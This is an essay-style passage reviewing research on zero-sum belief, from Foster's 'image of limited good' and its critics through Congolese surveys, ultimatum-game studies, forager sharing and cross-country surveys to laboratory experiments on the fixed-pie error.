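James Acheson, who studied the nearby community of Cuanajo, thought real scarcity explained more than Foster allowed. His 1972 article, *Limited Good or Limited Goods?*, takes as its main case the furniture trade, which offered the men of Cuanajo a new way to earn a living. According to the summary in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1972*, Acheson argued that good opportunities did most to bring about change, that the men's poverty affected whether they could seize them, and that men with high prestige and little to gain were the least likely to respond. If these factors fully explain how the men responded, an unspoken belief is not needed to explain it.

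Foster had already gone a long way towards this position. He writes that peasants will change "in short order" once initiative pays and their neighbours stop punishing it, and he reports that successful small traders were beginning to display their wealth and skip the festivals. Acheson's account leaves out the punishment. A carpenter who can afford a power saw may still not buy it because he expects his neighbours to accuse him of robbing them. Separating the two explanations would require finding villagers who could afford a profitable opportunity but refused it for fear of such accusations. They would be hard to find in Cuanajo, where most men were poor.

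James Gregory, who worked among the Mopan Maya of what is now Belize, offered another explanation in *Image of Limited Good, or Expectation of Reciprocity?* (1975). He argued that villagers expect people who are doing well to give more to those who are not. On this account, neighbours resent a rich man for keeping what he ought to share, and he hides his wealth to avoid their requests, even if nobody thinks he got rich at their expense.

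Foster's own observations come close to testing this. If Gregory is right, people should resent any rich neighbour who doesn't share, wherever his money came from, whereas if Foster is right, they should mind much less when it came from outside the village. Foster reports that neighbours generally did not criticise men who had earned money as labourers in the United States. Villagers who got help from a wealthy outsider made a point of telling people. When someone poor suddenly opened a shop, people said he had found buried treasure, which had belonged to nobody. This pattern favours Foster, though not decisively. He also says the migrants brought home significant capital, so their neighbours may have been content because they were getting a share.

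Trawick and Hornborg (2015), in *Revisiting the Image of Limited Good*, go further than Foster in defending the peasants. They argue that most of the goods people value really are limited, because they are made from finite raw materials using labour and energy. From cases where people successfully share scarce irrigation water, they conclude that people must see the world as a closed system to limit their consumption together. They also think a widespread shift towards this view has already begun, particularly in the global South, which is the opposite of the trend Wright and others describe.

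Their physical argument proves less than they want, since value can grow without any extra material. If one farmer has too many goats and another has too much grain, both gain from a swap, even though the total amount of goats and grain stays the same. The irrigation case is stronger evidence. Foster thought that people who face a fixed supply can either cooperate closely or each fend for themselves, and that peasants always seem to fend for themselves, for reasons he admitted were unclear. People who share out scarce water cooperate, so a belief that the supply is fixed does not by itself make people hostile to one another.

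### Asking people in Kananga

Bergeron and colleagues, whose model of discouraging beliefs builds on Foster's work, asked people directly about beliefs that Foster had only inferred. They surveyed about 200 residents of Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019. Kananga has about 1.6 million people, but nearly all its roads are unpaved, it lacks reliable electricity and running water, and farming is common inside the city.

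Respondents chose between two statements in each of six pairs, which covered personal earnings, business profits, village wealth, trade, power and happiness. In one pair, the choice was between saying that people in Kananga make money only when others lose it and saying that people can make money without anyone else losing it. Bergeron and colleagues combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, using a statistical method that finds the single factor that accounts for the most variation. That factor accounts for about 35% of the variation, compared with about 17% if the six answers had been unrelated. The answers therefore partly reflect something like the general outlook that Foster described, but most of the variation has other sources.

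The average score was 0.37 in 2015 and 0.16 in 2019. Both are closer to the non-zero-sum end of the scale, which counts against the view that people in pre-industrial conditions typically see life as zero-sum, although some respondents may have chosen the statement that sounded nicer. Between the surveys, a militia uprising killed an estimated 5,000 people in the region, and a great deal of foreign aid followed. Bergeron and colleagues suggest that the aid worked like Foster's buried treasure, as wealth that nobody else had to lose. The two samples differ in size and may differ in other ways, so some of the drop may not be real. If most of it is, zero-sum belief can fall by half in four years, much faster than one would expect of a worldview that parents pass on to their children.

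Other evidence suggests that the answers reflect people's circumstances. Residents who had formal jobs, or whose parents had, gave less zero-sum answers. So did residents whose home villages had received more rain during the first twenty years of their lives. The rainfall result is more persuasive because people's attitudes cannot affect how much rain falls.

Respondents with more zero-sum views were also more envious. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the index were, on average, 0.33 standard deviations more envious in 2015 and 0.19 in 2019. Either could cause the other, since people who resent a neighbour's success may come to believe that it made them worse off.

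The link with witchcraft is less certain. It was strong in 2015, but in 2019 it was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. By then hardly anyone reported such beliefs, so there was little variation to explain. The questions also asked about traditional religion, prayers and rituals for ancestors, and closeness to non-Christians, not about the fear that an envious neighbour will use magic to destroy the harvest, which is the subject of Foster's account and the model.

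People with more zero-sum views had slightly lower welfare, measured by education, employment and how rich they thought they were compared with others. With both surveys combined, a one-standard-deviation increase in the zero-sum index was associated with welfare about 6% of a standard deviation lower, a result that is only marginally significant. Bergeron and colleagues point out that most respondents live near subsistence, so there is little difference in welfare to detect.

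### The Joy of Destruction game

Bergeron and colleagues tested whether a zero-sum environment causes spite in an experiment with 124 of the people from the 2015 survey. Participants came to a laboratory in groups of about eight and first received money in one of two ways. In the zero-sum condition, they took a French test. The best performer won 15,000 Congolese francs, the second-best won 5,000 and the rest got 500 each. In the other condition, each person drew a marble for one of the same three prizes and put it back, so one person's prize did not reduce anyone else's chances.

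They then played a Joy of Destruction game. In each round, a player received 1,000 francs and a photograph of another member of the group. The player could privately do nothing, pay 100 francs to give the other person 500, or pay 100 francs to take 500 away from them. The last choice left the two with 600 francs less in total.

Players took money from winners 22% of the time after the marble draw and 44% of the time after the French test. The type of contest made no clear difference to how they treated people who had not won.

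This is strong evidence that the way people win affects how others treat them, but the two conditions differ in more than whether they are zero-sum. The French test rewards skill, while the other condition rewards luck. French is also the language of schooling in Congo, so the test may stir up resentment about education and class. Bergeron and colleagues chose the design because Foster thought villagers did not mind gains from luck, and the result holds when they adjust for the winners' education, jobs and apparent success. But these adjustments only account for who won, so they can't show whether players would have been just as spiteful after a French test that paid everyone who passed.

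The experiment also measured behaviour, so it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. A laboratory contest was enough to double the rate of costly spite towards winners, which suggests that such behaviour may not require deep beliefs. The behaviour Foster saw in Tzintzuntzan could therefore have come from the villagers' situation, without any unconscious picture of the universe.

### Markets and fair offers

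If commerce softens manners, people who trade more should treat strangers better. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, one of the Kananga researchers, had earlier tested this with a large group of colleagues. In their first round of studies, published from 2001, they ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous partner, and if the partner refuses, both get nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies with more market exchange and in those where people made their living by cooperating with non-relatives.

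In the first round, the researchers had ranked the societies by their own judgement of how much people traded. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) used a better measure, the share of its calories that a household buys. Across fifteen populations, average offers rose by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points for every 20-point rise in that share. In the dictator game, where the partner cannot refuse, the average gift was about 26% among Hadza foragers in Tanzania and about 47% in Missouri.

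These are correlations, and fair-minded communities may find it easier to attract traders. The pattern has been less reliable within single societies. Michael Gurven and colleagues found large differences between villages of the Tsimane in Bolivia, but contact with markets explained little of them. Local customs also affect how people play. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half, probably because a large gift there puts the receiver in debt. The partners in all these games were anonymous members of the player's own community, and people who are fair to them may be much less fair to foreigners.

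Even if markets make people fairer, we can learn little from the games about zero-sum belief, because they only show how people divide a fixed sum of money.

### Sharing and peace among foragers

The Hadza's low offers seem at odds with their daily life, in which they share meat widely. One reason for the difference is that people in camp can see a carcass and will ask for some of it, whereas nobody can ask in an anonymous game. Polly Wiessner noticed that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari were also less generous in the games than in ordinary life. Both cases suggest that a low offer is poor evidence of how people treat each other outside the experiment.

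Sharing food can be positive-sum even when the amount of food is fixed. Suppose that each of ten hunters kills a large animal on one day in ten, and that a family can eat only a tenth of it before the rest spoils. A family that keeps its kill has fresh meat on one day in ten and throws most of it away. If all ten families share, they have fresh meat on about two days in three (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65) and waste much less, without killing any more animals.

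The same logic can work between groups. Wiessner described how Ju/'hoansi kept exchange partners in distant camps, gave them gifts such as beads and arrows, and went to stay with them when food or water ran short at home. Since a drought rarely hits every place equally hard, camps could insure one another.

In *The Evolution of Peace* (2024), the anthropologist Luke Glowacki argues that humans are the only species with lasting, mutually beneficial relationships between unrelated groups. But a group may gain from peace while some of its young men gain more from stealing the neighbours' cattle, and the neighbours are likely to take revenge for a raid on anyone they can reach. Peace therefore requires each group to restrain its own members, which takes leaders, shared norms and some means of punishing people who break them. Glowacki thinks that cooperation between groups goes back at least 300,000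 years, but that the conditions for peace appeared only in the last 100,000 and probably coexisted with intermittent violence. He also notes that the abilities groups use to make peace allow them to fight on a larger scale.

The dates are the least secure part of his argument. Archaeologists in Kenya have found obsidian from about 300,000 years ago tens of kilometres from its source, which suggests contact between groups but doesn't show whether it was friendly. The evidence from living foragers is better, and enough to reject the idea that people before farming had no experience of mutual gain with outsiders.

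The fieldwork doesn't establish that foragers had a positive-sum view of the world. Ju/'hoansi hunters belittle their own kills, and their neighbours join in, so that no one becomes arrogant. People in Foster's villages were similarly quiet about their success, but the Ju/'hoansi also share generously. Playing down success is therefore weak evidence of what either group believes about wealth.

### Land

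Foster's theory was about peasants, whom he contrasted with foragers. He wrote that peasant families can grow their own food, build their own houses and sell their own produce, with an independence that is difficult in hunting and gathering societies. He also treated peasants as part of a larger society whose rulers hold the real power. Peasants in this sense have existed only as long as states have, which is about 5,000 of the roughly 300,000 years since our species appeared. Even if his theory was right about all of them, it wouldn't tell us what attitudes humans started with.

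Life may have become more zero-sum when people took up farming. A foraging band that falls out with its neighbours can often move, but a farmer who moves leaves behind cleared land and stored grain. Land can also pass to children, so a loss in one generation lasts into the next, and plots shrink as the population grows. In *Stone Age Economics*, Sahlins challenged the belief that Western civilisation gave people more leisure or affluence than hunter-gatherers had, partly by arguing that people who have to carry their possessions want few of them. His figures for hunter-gatherers' working hours left out much of the time they spent preparing food, but his point about possessions is sound, and where people own little, there is less to envy.

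Farming alone probably isn't the cause, however. Farmers with empty land nearby can give every child a field without taking one from anybody, and Foster treats the lack of such land as one reason village wealth was finite. Fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast did not farm, but they had rich salmon runs worth defending, along with hereditary ranks and slaves. The more likely cause is dependence on a scarce, valuable resource that people can keep others from using. If so, zero-sum conditions may have existed among only some foragers, spread as good land filled up, and eased when industry let output grow faster than population. They would then have risen and later fallen, rather than moving steadily in one direction.

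### Living societies and past ones

All of this evidence uses people alive in the last hundred years as stand-ins for people who died long ago. The foragers anthropologists have studied live mostly on land farmers did not want, in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic. Foragers once occupied fertile river valleys too, where they may have had more to fight over. The Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi have also dealt with herders, farmers and traders for generations, so some of their habits may be responses to those neighbours. Kananga, a large and mostly Christian city with recent experience of war and foreign aid, is an even less obvious model of the past.

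The same problem applies to Foster's village. Tzintzuntzan was the capital of a powerful state before the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century. Foster quotes the anthropologist Eric Wolf on Mexico's closed Indian peasant communities, which Wolf thought had formed after the Conquest. If Wolf was right, and Tzintzuntzan went through something similar, the outlook Foster recorded there may have been a product of colonial rule and only about four centuries old.

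## Surveys of zero-sum belief across countries and generations

Foster had to infer villagers' beliefs from their behaviour, but since 1990 interviewers have asked hundreds of thousands of people in dozens of countries directly about zero-sum belief. These surveys began far too late to show what anyone thought before industrialisation, but they may show whether people's beliefs depend on the conditions they grew up in, and perhaps which way beliefs have moved within living memory.

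### Four questions for Americans

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023 for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026). Respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. One was that when an ethnic group in the United States gets richer, it is usually at the expense of other groups. The other three were similar claims about non-citizens and citizens, countries that trade with each other, and income classes.

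The American team, which included Nunn from the Kananga survey, combined the answers in much the same way, into an index from 0 (least zero-sum) to 1. The average was 0.514 and the standard deviation 0.211. A single factor accounts for more than half of the variation in the four answers, compared with a quarter if they had been unrelated, so the answers partly reflect a general outlook. The average depends on how the questions were worded, so a value near 0.5 doesn't mean that Americans think half of life is zero-sum.

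All four statements express the zero-sum view, so a respondent who tends to agree with everything gets a high score. Chinoy and colleagues report that their main results held when they reworded the questions and when they looked separately at their most attentive respondents.

People who score high on zero-sum belief want tighter limits on immigration, but they also want more redistribution to the poor and more affirmative action for women and Black Americans. The link with redistribution is stronger among households earning over $100,000 than among the poorest. Rich people who think the rich gain at others' expense are apparently more willing to give up some of their gains. Zero-sum belief therefore doesn't always go with selfishness, and a decline in it wouldn't automatically make people more generous.

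### Family histories

Respondents also described their parents' and grandparents' lives. The table shows some of the differences in the index that Chinoy and colleagues found after adjusting for age, sex, education, party and other factors.

| Comparison | Difference in the index |
|---|---|
| Respondent one step richer than parents | −0.022 |
| Parents one step richer than grandparents | −0.024 |
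| Grandparents one step richer than great-grandparents | −0.018 |
| Respondent immigrated | −0.044 |
| A parent immigrated | −0.030 |
| A grandparent immigrated | −0.003 (not significant) |
| Respondent is Black rather than White | +0.048 |
| Black respondent reports an enslaved ancestor | +0.020 |
| White respondent reports an enslaved ancestor | +0.144 |
| Half the people in respondent's childhood county were slaves in 1860, rather than none | +0.017 |

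A "step" here is one place on a five-point scale from far below the average family's income to far above it. Each step up is associated with a fall of about a tenth of a standard deviation in the index. Only upward moves seem to matter, since people whose families had moved down were not clearly more zero-sum than people whose families had stayed where they were. Chinoy and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

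Few people know exactly how their great-grandparents' income compared with the neighbours', and resentment of the rich may affect how someone remembers the family's history. Chinoy and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the family's occupations, and upward mobility was still associated with less zero-sum belief.

However, the scale compares families with each other, so one can climb only if others slip back. That makes this kind of success close to zero-sum, and people who climb may be generalising wrongly from their own good fortune if they conclude that nobody had to lose. A country also can't make its citizens less zero-sum by moving them all up the scale. Growth is a better candidate for changing a whole society, because it can raise everyone's income at once.

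Immigrants scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on zero-sum belief than people without recent immigrant ancestors. Chinoy and colleagues suggest this is because immigrants saw themselves prosper without making anyone else poorer. But people who already believe they can get ahead without taking from others may also be more willing to emigrate. The difference disappears by the third generation, so this outlook doesn't seem to last long in families.

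The results for slavery are harder to interpret. Having an enslaved ancestor is associated with a difference in zero-sum belief that is seven times as large among White respondents as among Black respondents. Chinoy and colleagues argue that slavery and the racism that followed it affected all Black Americans, whether or not their own ancestors were enslaved. That could explain why the difference is small among Black respondents (44% of whom also didn't know whether they had an enslaved ancestor), but not why it is so large among White respondents.

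Careless answers may be part of the reason. In the later rounds of the survey, respondents saw a list of six episodes and said which applied to their ancestors. Almost 5% chose the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War and 11% chose the Holocaust. The US government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, who have far too few descendants to make up 5% of Americans. Respondents who say yes to everything will report persecuted ancestors and also agree with four zero-sum statements, which would create a link between the two. The county figures are more trustworthy because they come from the 1860 census, and the difference in those figures is much smaller.

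Counties still differ in zero-sum belief more than 150 years after abolition. Conformity may have preserved the belief after its original cause had gone, as in Gavrilets and Seabright's model. Unequal treatment may also have continued in some counties and kept the belief accurate there.

### Young people or later generations?

In the American survey, older people hold weaker zero-sum beliefs than younger people. The oldest and youngest generations differ by roughly a tenth of the scale, or half a standard deviation, which is larger than most of the differences in the table.

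Chinoy and colleagues point out that older generations also grew up when incomes were rising faster. Before 1970, the incomes of the poorer half of Americans rose by between 12% and 88% a decade. Since then, the change per decade has ranged from a 5% fall to a 14% rise. They attribute the generational gap in zero-sum belief to growth during childhood rather than to age itself, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026). The American data can't establish this, because everyone of a given age in a single survey was born at about the same time.

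We can't tell from one survey whether young people are more zero-sum because of their age or their generation. Suppose that in 2022 the average score was 0.56 among 25-year-olds and 0.46 among 75-year-olds. If people become less zero-sum as they get older, buy homes and stop competing for jobs, then 25-year-olds in 1972 would also have scored 0.56, and the country has not changed. If people instead form their view of the world in youth and keep it, then the 25-year-olds of 1972 would have scored 0.46, as they did in 2022, and young Americans have become more zero-sum.

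Repeating the survey helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that each year of ageing lowers a person's score by 0.002, while changing times raise everybody's score by 0.002 a year. Together the two effects come to

−0.002 × age + 0.002 × calendar year = 0.002 × year of birth

since the calendar year minus a person's age is the year of birth. Nobody's score ever changes, and each generation starts out slightly more zero-sum than the last. The data would look exactly as they would if neither ageing nor the times had any effect and only the year of birth mattered.

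### Growth in the first twenty years of life

The World Values Survey (2021), an international project that has run since the 1980s, has asked people to place themselves on a ten-point scale from "People can only get rich at the expense of others" to "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Chinoy and colleagues used answers from about 192,000 people in 72 countries to compare countries that grew at different times. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the most zero-sum, and calculated how fast each person's country had grown during that person's first twenty years.

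Chinoy and colleagues examined whether economic growth during a person's youth reduces zero-sum belief by comparing age gaps across countries. If it does, the old should be less zero-sum relative to the young in a country that grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s and slowly afterwards than in one that did the reverse. If only age mattered, the gap would be the same in both. They made many such comparisons at once, adjusting for age, year of birth, and the country and wave in which each person took the survey.

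They found that people who had experienced more growth when young held less zero-sum beliefs. The slope was −0.372 (standard error 0.099) in a sample of 91,029 people. Growth is expressed as a fraction, so one extra percentage point a year goes with a score 0.0037 lower on the 0-to-1 scale.

The slope is small. Suppose one person's country grew by 1% a year during their youth and another's grew by 4%. Over twenty years, income would rise by 22% in the first country and 119% in the second. The slope implies a difference in belief between the two people of 0.011, which is a tenth of a point on the original ten-point scale and less than 4% of a standard deviation.

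The effect is probably real, since the estimate is nearly four times its standard error. This evidence is also more persuasive than what people report about their ancestors, because a child can't cause a country's economy to grow. But countries that grow quickly also tend to change in other ways. They may build schools or emerge from a war, and either could alter how children see the world.

The question is also a rough measure of belief. When Chinoy and colleagues asked it of 8,801 of their American respondents, the answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the four-part index. If much of the variation in people's answers is noise, growth may matter more for their settled beliefs than 4% of a standard deviation suggests. The two statements also aren't exact opposites. Someone might think that wealth can grow but never enough for everyone, or that it grows but the rich still get their share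 by exploiting people.

### Rich and poor countries

The past was poorer than the present, so attitudes in poor countries today may hint at past attitudes. *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* (Różycka-Tran, Alessandri and colleagues, 2018) combined two rounds of surveys covering 11,368 students in 43 countries. Students rated eight statements, such as "Life is so devised that when somebody gains, others have to lose". The researchers put the results on a seven-point scale, and the overall average was 3.66, a little below the midpoint.

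National averages for zero-sum belief ranged from 2.89 in the Czech Republic and 2.93 in Israel to 4.26 in Nepal and 4.34 in Taiwan. The belief was stronger in countries with lower national income and in more collectivist countries, where people expect their relatives or group to look after them in return for loyalty. An earlier study of 37 countries using the same questions found a similar pattern. Within countries, students who saw life as zero-sum trusted others less and thought themselves worse off.

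This gives some support to the idea that people were more zero-sum when the world was poorer. But the average resident of Kananga, which is far poorer than almost any of these countries, gave answers closer to the positive-sum end, though to different questions. University students are also unusual, especially where few people go to university, and many may be competing for limited places and jobs.

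The ranking of countries doesn't match their growth rates either. Students in China and Vietnam, who grew up during some of the fastest growth in history, averaged 4.07 and 4.20. Russian students averaged 3.15, even though many of them must have been born during or shortly before the economic collapse of the 1990s. So something other than economic growth during people's youth explains most of the differences between countries. Translation and customs that long predate the students' childhoods could both be factors. This doesn't contradict Chinoy and colleagues, who compared people within countries.

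### Doing worse than one's parents

In *The Role of Social Mobility Experience in Zero-Sum Beliefs*, Liu and Stutzer (2024) used the same World Values Survey question to study social mobility among 106,270 people aged 25 or over in 68 countries. They compared men's education with their fathers' and women's with their mothers', assuming that people mostly measure themselves against the parent of their own sex.

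The survey didn't record the education of these people's parents, so Liu and Stutzer used World Bank data to estimate how likely each person was to have moved up or down, given their country, sex, decade of birth and education. Across the whole sample, the average chance was 56% for having moved up and 4% for having moved down.

The predicted zero-sum score is 0.070 higher, on the 0-to-1 scale, for a man who is certain to have moved down than for a man with no chance of having done so. There was no effect for women. The chance of having moved up made no clear difference for either sex. Liu and Stutzer think that men react more strongly because traditional norms tie a man's status more closely to his education. In line with this, the link between moving down and zero-sum belief was clear among men with traditional views about the sexes, such as that men make better political leaders, and weak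 among other men.

This is the opposite of the American result, where upward moves mattered and downward moves did not. But the two studies measured different things. Chinoy and colleagues asked where families stood relative to others, and people who have overtaken their neighbours will probably notice. Liu and Stutzer compared people's schooling with their parents'. Having more was so common in the twentieth century that it may have seemed unremarkable, while having less than one's father was unusual and more likely to feel like a defeat. This would explain why the results differ, but neither study tested it.

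The effect on men is also modest in practice, because being certain to have moved down is an extreme case. If 15% of the men in one group and 5% in another have moved down, the predicted difference between the groups is only 0.007. Liu and Stutzer also found that the result changed noticeably when they left out Germany, but not when they left out any other single country. Still, they got almost the same figure for men when they estimated mobility from a different set of surveys.

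Liu and Stutzer found that people respond to the mobility experienced by others of the same sex, generation and level of education, but found no sign that they respond to mobility in their society as a whole. A growing economy may therefore do little to change the outlook of a group that is falling behind.

### Comparing one wave with the next

None of this evidence directly shows whether people have become more or less zero-sum over time. The obvious approach would be to compare answers over time in countries where the World Values Survey has asked its question repeatedly, but there appears to be no sound published series of this kind.

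The survey included the question in four waves between 1990 and 2014 but not in the seventh, so it doesn't show how people's views have changed since 2014. In the fifth wave (2005–2009), 74,544 people answered. Of these, 7.7% chose the most zero-sum point on the scale, 15.8% chose the most positive-sum point, and 61% chose a point somewhere in the positive-sum half. In the sixth wave, 9.4% chose the most zero-sum point, according to the counts in IHSN's *Wealth accumulation (V101)*, a page in a catalogue of survey data.

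The rise from 7.7% to 9.4% does not establish a trend, because the two waves covered different countries. Suppose one wave covers ten countries with an average score of 0.35 each. Before the next wave, five of them drop out and five countries that have always averaged 0.50 join. The overall average rises from 0.35 to 0.425, although nobody has changed their mind. The figures also count every respondent equally, so countries with more respondents have more influence on the result. Following the same countries with properly weighted data, which are public, would avoid both problems.

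### Racism in remembered decades

In *Whites See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game That They Are Now Losing* (2011), the psychologists Michael Norton and Samuel Sommers asked Black and White Americans how much discrimination each group had faced in each decade since the 1950s. White respondents thought that discrimination against Black people had fallen steeply while discrimination against White people had risen, and that by the 2000s White people faced more discrimination than Black people.

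The ratings cover sixty years, but all the respondents gave them in the same period. They rated some decades from memory, and many rated others from before they were born. The study therefore shows what people in the early twenty-first century believed about the 1950s, but not whether White Americans in that decade thought about race in a more or less zero-sum way than their grandchildren do.

People can also think that one kind of discrimination fell while another rose without thinking that one must rise when the other falls. They might believe that civil rights laws reduced one kind and that badly designed university admissions policies later created the other. Beliefs about race also may not match a person's general outlook. Chinoy and colleagues found that Black Americans were more zero-sum than White Americans on a broader index of zero-sum thinking.

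### A reversal in rich countries?

Some journalists have concluded that zero-sum belief is rising again in rich countries. The Kluwer Mediation Blog describes a *Financial Times* chart in which people born in the mid-1940s were the most positive-sum and people born in the early 1990s the least. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* wrote, in a column reposted by Today in the Markets, that the average answer in high-income countries had become 20% more zero-sum over the last century. The World Values Survey first asked the question in 1990, so the century must refer to birth years.

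The survey has no answers from these two generations at the same age. Someone born in 1946 was 44 in 1990, while someone born in 1992 was 22 in 2014, the last year the survey included the question. If people become less zero-sum as they get older, some or all of the apparent reversal could disappear as the younger group ages.

Slower growth probably explains part of the difference, but only a small part, judging by the international estimate. In the best decade for poorer Americans, their incomes rose by 88%, or about 6.5% a year. Even if one generation had enjoyed that rate throughout its youth and another had seen no growth, the slope implies a gap of 0.024 between them. The gap between old and young Americans is several times larger. Growth may have a stronger effect in the United States or on the four-part index, or most of the gap may have other causes, including age.

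The economist Tim Harford (2025), in *The zero-sum mindset is no mystery*, thinks that people are responding to real conditions. He blames slow growth and bad politics for creating too many situations in which one person has to lose for another to gain. He adds that people with PhDs may be the most zero-sum of all, perhaps because they have had to compete for scarce scholarships and research posts. The claim about PhDs is less certain than it sounds, because Chinoy and colleagues group PhDs with other postgraduate degrees and describe the pattern as less robust than their others. But Harford's general point is sound. If younger people face more zero-sum competition for houses and good jobs than their parents did, a more zero-sum outlook may be accurate.

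A post on Econlib raises the possibility of a "death spiral" in which zero-sum beliefs lead to bad economic policies, the policies slow growth, and slow growth makes people more zero-sum. Each link is plausible, but the last one looks weak. The slope implies that a fall in growth of one percentage point raises zero-sum belief by only about 0.004. To sustain the spiral at full strength, that rise would have to cut growth by another percentage point.

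The same calculation casts doubt on the more hopeful idea that economic growth moved people away from an ancient zero-sum outlook. Before industrialisation, people grew up with almost no growth in income per head, while people in rich countries have since grown up with something like 2% a year. The slope implies that this change would have lowered zero-sum belief by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true effect could be larger if parents pass part of it on to their children, so that it builds up over many generations, or if the level of income matters more than its growth.

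The surveys provide reasonable evidence that economic growth during people's youth makes them slightly less zero-sum. They also make a recent reversal in some rich countries plausible, though young people there may still become less zero-sum as they age. The surveys don't measure whether zero-sum belief declined over the long run. If it did, economic growth during people's youth was probably not enough to cause the decline.

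## Laboratory experiments on zero-sum judgement and cooperation

If people today act less competitively than their great-grandparents did, either their attitudes or their situations have changed. Surveys can't easily show which, but in an experiment the researcher sets the payoffs. Participants who see only conflict when both sides could gain have therefore misread the situation. And if students in 2017 play the same game more cooperatively than students did in 1956, the rules can't explain the difference.

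### The fixed-pie error

Negotiators often assume that whatever is good for the other side is equally bad for them. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie error. Suppose a company and a new employee must agree on her pay and holiday. Higher pay is worth 2 points to her, and an extra week of holiday is worth 6. To the company, lower pay is worth 6 and refusing the extra week is worth 2.

| Agreement | Employee | Company |
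|---|---|---|
| Split the difference on both | 4 | 4 |
| Lower pay, extra week | 6 | 6 |
| Higher pay, no extra week | 2 | 2 |

She and the company both do better if she gives way on pay in return for the holiday than if they split the difference, even though splitting it looks fair. She will miss this deal if she assumes that the company cares about holiday as much as she does.

The psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie reported in 1990 that negotiators often wrongly assume a negotiation is zero-sum and earn less than they could. According to the review *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023), people make this error less often when they have to explain their beliefs, when more than two parties are negotiating, and when they expect a friendly counterpart. Practice may also help. *Listen to grandma—life's not a zero-sum game* (UChicago News) reports that two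 teachers of a negotiation course noticed their students treated every negotiation as zero-sum at first and cooperated much more by the end of term.

Researchers design these exercises to include a deal that is better for both sides. The experiments therefore show that people overlook mutual gains, but not how often they wrongly expect conflict in ordinary life. Two people haggling over the price of a used car, for example, are right to think that every pound the buyer saves is a pound the seller loses.

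### Who gains when someone buys a shirt?

Buying something is a simpler case than negotiating a contract, and economists usually assume that both sides gain from it, since otherwise one of them would refuse. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, tested whether other people agree. They described twelve everyday exchanges to American volunteers online. In one, Sally pays Tony $30 for a shirt. In another, two colleagues swap a Burger King hamburger for a McDonald's one. Participants rated how well off each person was afterwards, from −5 (worse than before) to 5 (better than before). The 86 people in the final sample gave these answers:

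| | Better off | No change | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| Sellers | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| People who swapped goods | 45% | 41% | 14% |

Johnson and colleagues emphasise that 88% of participants rated at least one exchange as zero-sum or worse. That makes the belief sound more common than it was, because each person had twelve chances to give such an answer. When the researchers added the buyer's and seller's ratings, the total was zero or negative in only about 19% of purchases. Someone who gives Sally −1 and Tony 3 denies that both gained but still thinks the purchase produced a net gain, so denying mutual gain is a different mistake from believing that the total is fixed.

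The researchers offer two explanations. People may overvalue money relative to what it buys, as the mercantilists Adam Smith criticized did, and so see whoever ends up with the cash as the winner. Or they may forget to consider why the buyer wanted the item.

They changed the descriptions to test these explanations. The table combines the original result with results from follow-up experiments in the supplement to their journal article, *Win–Win Denial* (2021).

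| Change to the description or question | Purchases in which the buyer seemed worse off |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| The buyer "wanted" the item | 13% |
| The buyer had a specific reason, such as loving a singer who wore the shirt | 12% |
| Does the buyer *believe* she is better off? | 21% |
| Price in hours of work instead of money | 25% |
| Price in both money and hours of work | 32% |

Telling people that Sally bought the shirt because she wanted it gave them almost no new information, yet it cut the apparent losses by more than half. This is good evidence that they hadn't been thinking about her reasons. The evidence about money is weaker, because the drop from 32% to 25% could be due to chance. However, a version in which the same people saw both kinds of price also reduced the gap between buyers and sellers.

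Making the participant the buyer ("You pay Tony $30 for a shirt") didn't reduce zero-sum judgements. Johnson and colleagues think people judge other people's purchases by their own tastes, so they give similar answers about Sally and themselves. Someone who dislikes chocolate will think a $2 chocolate bar is a waste of money whoever buys it.

In a further experiment, participants first said which of the two things each person preferred. Nearly all answered that the buyer preferred the item to the money. Those who got every such question right still thought the buyer had lost in 26% of these purchases, compared with 42% when participants weren't asked about preferences. Johnson and colleagues treat this as a remaining error. But people do buy things they want and later regret, so someone who thinks a shirt can be a bad purchase for a willing buyer isn't necessarily confused.

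The answers about swaps are also more reasonable than they look, because "no change" is probably close to the truth when two colleagues exchange similar hamburgers.

Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado (2026, *Losers and winners*) later asked similar questions about kidneys, surrogacy and sex work, as well as ordinary goods. American participants mostly thought that one side gained at the other's expense in both kinds of exchange. They may be more pessimistic than Johnson's participants, but the two studies' percentages aren't comparable because the researchers left out answers in which either party's situation stayed the same.

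These experiments are recent, so they can't show whether the error used to be more common. They do show that it is easy to reduce, at least for a few minutes. Education might have a more lasting effect, but the evidence is mixed. Davidai and Tepper report that people with formal training in economics are much less likely to see trade and immigration as zero-sum. But in the pooled data for *Win–Win Denial*, the number of economics courses people had taken made no clear difference to their answers about shirts and haircuts.

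### Did zero-sum belief evolve?

Johnson and colleagues point out that economists from Adam Smith to Paul Krugman have had to make the case for trade again in each generation. They take this as a sign that zero-sum thinking comes naturally. Smith's own explanation, that some merchants profit from spreading such thinking, could also explain why economists have had to keep arguing against it.

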